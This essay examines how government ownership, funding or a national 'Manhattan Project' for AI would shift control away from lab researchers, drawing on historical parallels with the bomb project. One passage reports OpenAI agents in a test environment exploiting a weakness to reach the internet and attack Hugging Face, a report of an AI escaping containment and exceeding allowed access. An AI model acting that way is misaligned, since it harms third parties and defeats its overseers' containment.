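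## What would a government-run AI project mean for researchers' control?

In 2026 the US government influences AI labs mainly by buying their models and asking them to delay releases. Some politicians, officials and AI executives have suggested that it go further by owning part of the labs, backing favoured companies with money and computing power, or building advanced AI itself in a single national project. Each of these plans could take decisions away from people at the labs, but often those people would be executives, because researchers have already lost a good deal of control to their employers.

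### Public shares in the labs

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and President Trump both spoke favorably of the government owning shares in AI companies. Dolan's Reuters column, *Automatic for the people?*, describes reports of early talks between officials and AI companies, including OpenAI, about the companies giving up shares voluntarily. The returns could pay for public projects or go to households as dividends. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, reports that by July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give up 5 percent. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, thought the move could improve relations with the administration and prevent a public backlash.

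An owner of 5 percent with no seat on the board has little say over anything a lab does, so the same people would still make all five decisions. Sanders wants a much larger stake. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* reports that his bill would transfer half the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other leading companies to a public fund, with voting shares and equal representation on each board. Government directors could block a plan to study something, release a model or sell it to a particular customer, but with only half the seats they would need another director's support to impose a plan of their own. Owning shares would not by itself introduce clearances or secrecy rules, and researchers would gain a say only if one side chose a researcher as a director.

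Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, would keep the government's stake passive. A separate fund would hold it, with few or no votes and no power to direct models' outputs. He worries that a government cannot credibly be a company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at the same time. For example, if officials had controlled half of Anthropic's board during its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, they could have pressed for "all lawful uses" from inside the company, and no court would have heard the dispute.

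### Backing a champion

A government can also gain influence over selected companies by giving them what they lack. India lends public computing power to domestic AI developers, and Kalash mentions reports that the government could take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI. A small company that depends on the state for computing is in a similar position to Columbia's physicists in 1940, who needed federal money for graphite. The largest American labs are far richer, so the US government would have to offer them a great deal to gain the same influence.

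The United States has not picked one AI company as a national champion. Its main public programme is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy runs to apply AI to science. By February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to the national security publication War on the Rocks. That November, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) launched the mission as an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

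The mission is much less like the Manhattan Project than this suggests. The order requires the Energy Secretary to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, and to list at least 20 problems for it to work on, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear fusion and semiconductors. The President's science adviser reviews the list, and other agencies can add to it. Outside users have to meet "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" and follow rules on classification and exports. The Secretary writes the policies on who owns any discoveries, including those from AI-directed experiments.

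Officials therefore decide what the platform is for and who may use it, and they have a large say in what users can share. Scientists still mostly choose their own methods. The order sets up no board or appeal process for objecting to the list of problems, but a scientist who dislikes the conditions can work somewhere else. Companies are also contributing resources to the project, whereas in 1940 the government paid the laboratories. According to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, several leading AI developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing to the mission.

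A government could strongly influence AI research without owning or funding any of it. The same column proposes that Trump get each frontier lab to use at least 75 percent of its computing power to serve customers and outside researchers, and no more than a quarter to improve its own models. By one estimate, the labs now use less than 40 percent to run their models for users. Such a deal would affect the most basic of the five decisions, what the labs study, because their researchers would have much less computing power to test ideas for better models.

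### A Manhattan Project by contract

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the best-known proposal for a national effort in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The Commission advises Congress on China, and all 12 of its members approved the report. The report's leading recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. It defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would give the project a "DX" rating, the top priority in its system for defence orders.

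One of the commissioners, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through "contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the Manhattan Project had also consisted of contracts with industry. That is largely true, but it is not very reassuring, because a contract's terms can leave researchers almost free or restrict whom they may talk to. Columbia accepted secrecy rules along with its uranium contract, and in 1943 the Army gained authority over university research by taking over the contracts.

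The Commission did not say which kind it had in mind. Within days, Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, listed the gaps in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Nobody had said who would choose among the leading labs' different technical approaches, or whether the labs would have to merge. The Commission also had not said whether the many foreign citizens at these companies could take part, or whether the military would release the results. Ball's questions cover methods, staff, publication and use, which are four of the five decisions.

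He was more definite about the priority rating. It would put the government first in line for Nvidia's new chips, chips already in American data centres and the AI models themselves, though it would not let the government seize a company's property. General Groves fought for a similar rating in 1942 because other war work was taking the materials he needed. In AI, those made to wait would include other AI researchers, so a lab outside the programme could keep its staff and ideas but lose the means to test them.

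Ball noticed that the words "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seemed to appear nowhere else in the nearly 800-page report, and he suspected that somebody had wanted to test reactions by inserting the recommendation. He also doubted that bigger models would improve enough to justify $100 billion data centres. AI has advanced so quickly since 2024 that this doubt now carries less weight, but his questions about who would be in charge are as good as before.

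A classified AI project might have to turn away some of the foreign researchers it most needed, because American security clearances normally require citizenship. The Manhattan Project made exceptions when it had to. Enrico Fermi, for example, was still an Italian citizen when his group started the first reactor in 1942.

### One national project

In conversation, Altman has gone further than the Commission. In early March 2026, soon after the ban on Anthropic, he said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he did not think it very likely on the current path. Futurism, a technology news site, reported this alongside a blunter warning from Alex Karp, head of the defence contractor Palantir, that companies which threatened everyone's office jobs while snubbing the military would end up nationalized. The journalist Casey Newton doubted that Altman wanted a takeover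 any time soon. The 5 percent offer four months later fits Newton's reading, since it would share the profits and leave the managers in charge.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers a "US National Project," in which the US races to build AI far beyond human ability and then uses it to control AI development worldwide. To start the project, the government might nationalize the labs, set up its own, or begin with a partnership and take full control later. Barnett and Scher regard the project as unacceptably dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of such AI.

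To keep its lead, the project would probably have to absorb the other labs or stop them. Barnett and Scher list possible inducements, such as pay, computing power, help with security and appeals to patriotism, as well as legal orders under the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* how this might work without formally nationalizing any company. If the Act let the President direct enough of the country's computing power to the project, nobody outside it could train a frontier model. She adds that whether the government could use the Act this way is disputed.

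All five decisions would then belong to the project. Secrecy would be strict, because the plan depends on rivals not getting the models or the methods behind them. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of requiring employees to report foreign travel, and suggest watching other countries for experts who have disappeared from public view or stopped publishing. Missing publications have exposed a secret project before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

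They mostly ask questions about oversight, including "How could such a project be publicly accountable, if this is a goal?" Hastings-Woodhouse offers some answers, though she takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. She would give researchers considerably more power than the Manhattan Project did.

Under her plan, any member of the technical staff who thought a model was becoming dangerous could have a senior colleague on duty stop its training at once, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Keeping the training stopped would need approval from increasingly senior people, partly in case somebody was using safety as an excuse for sabotage. Staff with less urgent concerns could take them to a panel of experts outside their chain of command, stay anonymous by having someone else speak for them, and appeal if they lost. Leo Szilard asked for a similar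 body in 1944, a permanent board to which scientists could bring their objections.

A civilian board of experts on AI risk, with legal power from Congress, would sit above them. The project could not train a large new model, use it internally or give it access to more systems unless a large majority of the board agreed that this was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Interim Committee of 1945, whose four physicists could only advise. No scientific body in the American bomb programme had such a veto. The nearest precedent is the veto that Pyotr Kapitsa asked Stalin for and did not get.

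The Interim Committee, which she also cites, is a poor example of keeping atomic energy in civilian hands. Its members were civilians, but they helped prepare the May-Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers run the whole programme.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also limit the board to judging technical safety and leave the strategic use of AI to the President and other officials, because she fears giving too much power to a few experts. She admits the line is hard to draw. Joseph Rotblat, for example, left Los Alamos because Germany was not building a bomb. Under her plan he could have stopped an unsafe experiment, but his actual objection would have been outside the board's remit. Staff who took their concerns further would also have little legal protection. The law covers contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove about a model that has not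 yet caused harm.

### Could AI researchers bargain as the physicists did?

The physicists who kept Los Alamos civilian in 1943 had rare skills, knew one another well and already had important war work elsewhere. AI researchers also have rare skills, and several rich companies compete to hire them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back. He returned within five days. Few groups of scientists have shown so much power over an employer, but they used it to reinstate Altman and did not ask for a say in how the company used its models.

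In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google announced that it would not renew its contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms.

The staff won at Google, but the Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, and its leaders wrote that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. The pledge lasted less than seven years because it was company policy, which executives could withdraw. Robert Bacher's superiors at Los Alamos could not cancel his conditional resignation, because it was his own decision.

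The largest protest of 2026 followed an accident in July. OpenAI was testing many AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) in a closed environment. According to War on the Rocks, the agents found a weakness, used it to reach the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information they needed for their task. Over 1,300 employees of frontier labs then signed an open letter asking to "pace the frontier". Townhall describes the letter as an appeal to the industry, while *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) describes it as a call for governments to act.

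Dario Amodei of Anthropic then published an essay calling for slower gains in capability, and within days Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had signed on. Trump invited industry leaders to the White House, where each developer agreed to let outside evaluators work inside its labs, among other obligations. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with the companies. RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) lists its four leaders. None is an AI researcher, and one, Emil Michael, had led the Pentagon's case against Anthropic.

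It is hard to know how much of this the letter achieved. The accident had also frightened the public, and the executives had their own reasons to want common rules. The evaluators are a real concession, but they watch the labs and do not by themselves slow anyone down. Researchers raised the subject, executives negotiated the terms, and officials took over the follow-up. Control of atomic policy moved upward in a similar way in 1941, from the physicists to Vannevar Bush and then to a small group around the President.

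Employees of AI companies also persuaded a judge in the Anthropic case, but there too they wanted the same thing as an AI company. War on the Rocks points out that AI workers have asked for regulation and resigned publicly, but that company heads still decide when to release a model.

A single national project would take away most of what makes these protests work. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave in 2023 because Microsoft was ready to hire them. If the government had absorbed or shut down every other frontier lab, a researcher who quit would have to change fields or move abroad, and a government worried about leaks might try to stop them from moving. Open letters would be risky too, because the signers could not explain their reasons without revealing secrets. Szilard's 1945 petition had that problem and was filed away. The best time for researchers to demand terms would be before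 they joined, as it was for the physicists who met Oppenheimer in New York.

### When AI does more of the research

Groves gave way in 1943 because he could not build the bomb without those particular scientists. AI labs may be starting to need their researchers less. Fist and colleagues describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development, where its abilities double every seven months, and of cybersecurity, where they double every five. They think the evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much this would speed up AI progress overall.

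AI agents could weaken researchers' bargaining power, though this is an inference. A threat to walk out is much less serious if a few dozen people and a large number of agents can continue the work. Agents do not resign over a contract or sign petitions. They may refuse a task, but only if their training leads them to, and whoever runs the project controls the training.

AI agents could also give a small number of researchers more influence. Somebody has to decide which questions the agents pursue and check their answers, and a mistake there would affect everything the agents did. Barnett and Scher expect expert human labour to be scarce when AI can automate safety research, so they want people to prepare lists of well-defined projects in advance. If they are right, perhaps twenty senior researchers might be as hard to replace as Bethe or Bacher was, and their opinions would matter more than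 a letter with 1,300 signatures. Everyone else might have about as much say as the drafted technicians at Los Alamos.

### How far the comparison with the bomb holds

Physicists did the first experiments towards the atomic bomb, imposed the first secrecy and asked for the US government's help. Mint, an Indian newspaper, calls the Manhattan Project and AI development opposites because, it says, the government started and oversaw the whole effort to build the bomb. That common view is wrong about the beginning, but Mint is right about who paid. The government had to build the factories for the bomb, while private companies have built the frontier AI models and the data centres that run them.

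The historian Adam Tooze argues in *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"* that the leading figures in AI today are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest, rather than scientists, soldiers or officials. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and asked to pace development, many people suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their position. Nobody had reason to suspect Szilard of seeking a commercial advantage. Tooze adds that large tech companies at first paid for AI with their own cash, but that Wall Street has since become deeply involved.

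This matters for researchers because their employers have already taken much of the control that the Army took from the physicists. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how a model's abilities grow with its size, data and computing power. Fist and colleagues want the companies to publish this kind of detail again, because much of the best information about AI research now stays inside the companies. No law requires them to disclose most of it, so they release a limited amount or nothing.

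A researcher at a frontier lab in 2026 usually cannot publish an important method without permission, and executives decide what the lab will build and who may buy it. If a national project took over the lab, the government would make those decisions instead. Researchers could be worse off, because the government can imprison people for revealing secrets, while a company can only sue or fire them. They could also gain modestly if an act of Congress gave them a right to halt a dangerous training run, which would be stronger than a company policy that executives can rewrite.

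Unlike the bomb project, the labs also have customers. A government that took over a lab would have to decide whether to keep selling its models, and businesses that depended on them would object to losing them. In the 1990s, companies with products to sell helped defeat controls on encryption. But selling AI widely also makes it harder to keep safe. War on the Rocks compares the labs with the armed forces, which guard nuclear weapons closely to prevent theft or unauthorized launch. AI companies make money by spreading their product as fast and as widely as they can. In July, OpenAI failed to keep its own agents inside a test.

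Another objection is to the race itself. The Manhattan Project was secret, and *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) notes that its security officers would have visited anyone who called for it in public. The Commission announced its race to everyone, including China. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and two co-authors warned that such a push could provoke rivals to sabotage it or strike first. Experts at RAND thought Schmidt and his co-authors were too optimistic that countries could keep one another in check this way, since an AI project might be spread over many sites and hard to find. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) describes both views.

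The history is still useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 studies that use the nuclear past to give advice about AI. She accepts most of the usual objections to the comparison, including that AI has many civilian uses, that software is hard to detect and that private companies lead the field. But she found that many of the studies made arguments that did not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrowed ideas such as deterrence to describe how rival countries might behave. Some used nuclear history as a warning. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead, and a similar proposal for AI could fail for the same reason. Others pointed out that governments had once seriously discussed giving up the bomb to an international body,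 which makes bold proposals for AI easier to raise.

Her method favours this conclusion because she left out works that discussed the analogy without drawing recommendations from it. Her sample therefore consists of people who had already found it useful. The review is better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of how often it misleads them. One of the 43 works, Zaidi and Dafoe's history of early atomic diplomacy, does bear directly on scientists' control. They concluded that secrecy can severely damage an organization's ability to deliberate, which is much the same as what Szilard had said about Chicago in 1944.

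### Would the public have more say?

Supporters of public control usually worry less about researchers than about everyone else. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it cannot be left to "oligarchs". War on the Rocks, which argues for regulation, compares the accountability of presidents and AI executives more carefully. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters elect the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an illegal order. The head of an AI company also makes decisions that could harm millions of people, but answers mainly to investors.

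This argues strongly against leaving everything to the companies, but less strongly for a new Manhattan Project, because the old one escaped most of those checks. In December 1942, Bush told Roosevelt that defending the project's budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous" to secrecy. Wellerstein describes officials turning away members of Congress who asked questions, and later letting in a few on the understanding that they would approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet. The final cost was about five times the $400 million Bush had estimated in December 1942. The project's purpose also changed, from deterring a German bomb to using an American one on Japan, and hardly anyone outside the project could have noticed.

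A project under a President is therefore more accountable than a company only if people outside it can find out what it is doing. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would help, since it adds inspectors who report to Congress and a board whose members the Senate might confirm. Without such oversight, the public could know less than it does now. The labs keep many secrets, but their employees can write open letters, customers can test their models, and a judge could make the Pentagon explain in public why it had banned one of them.
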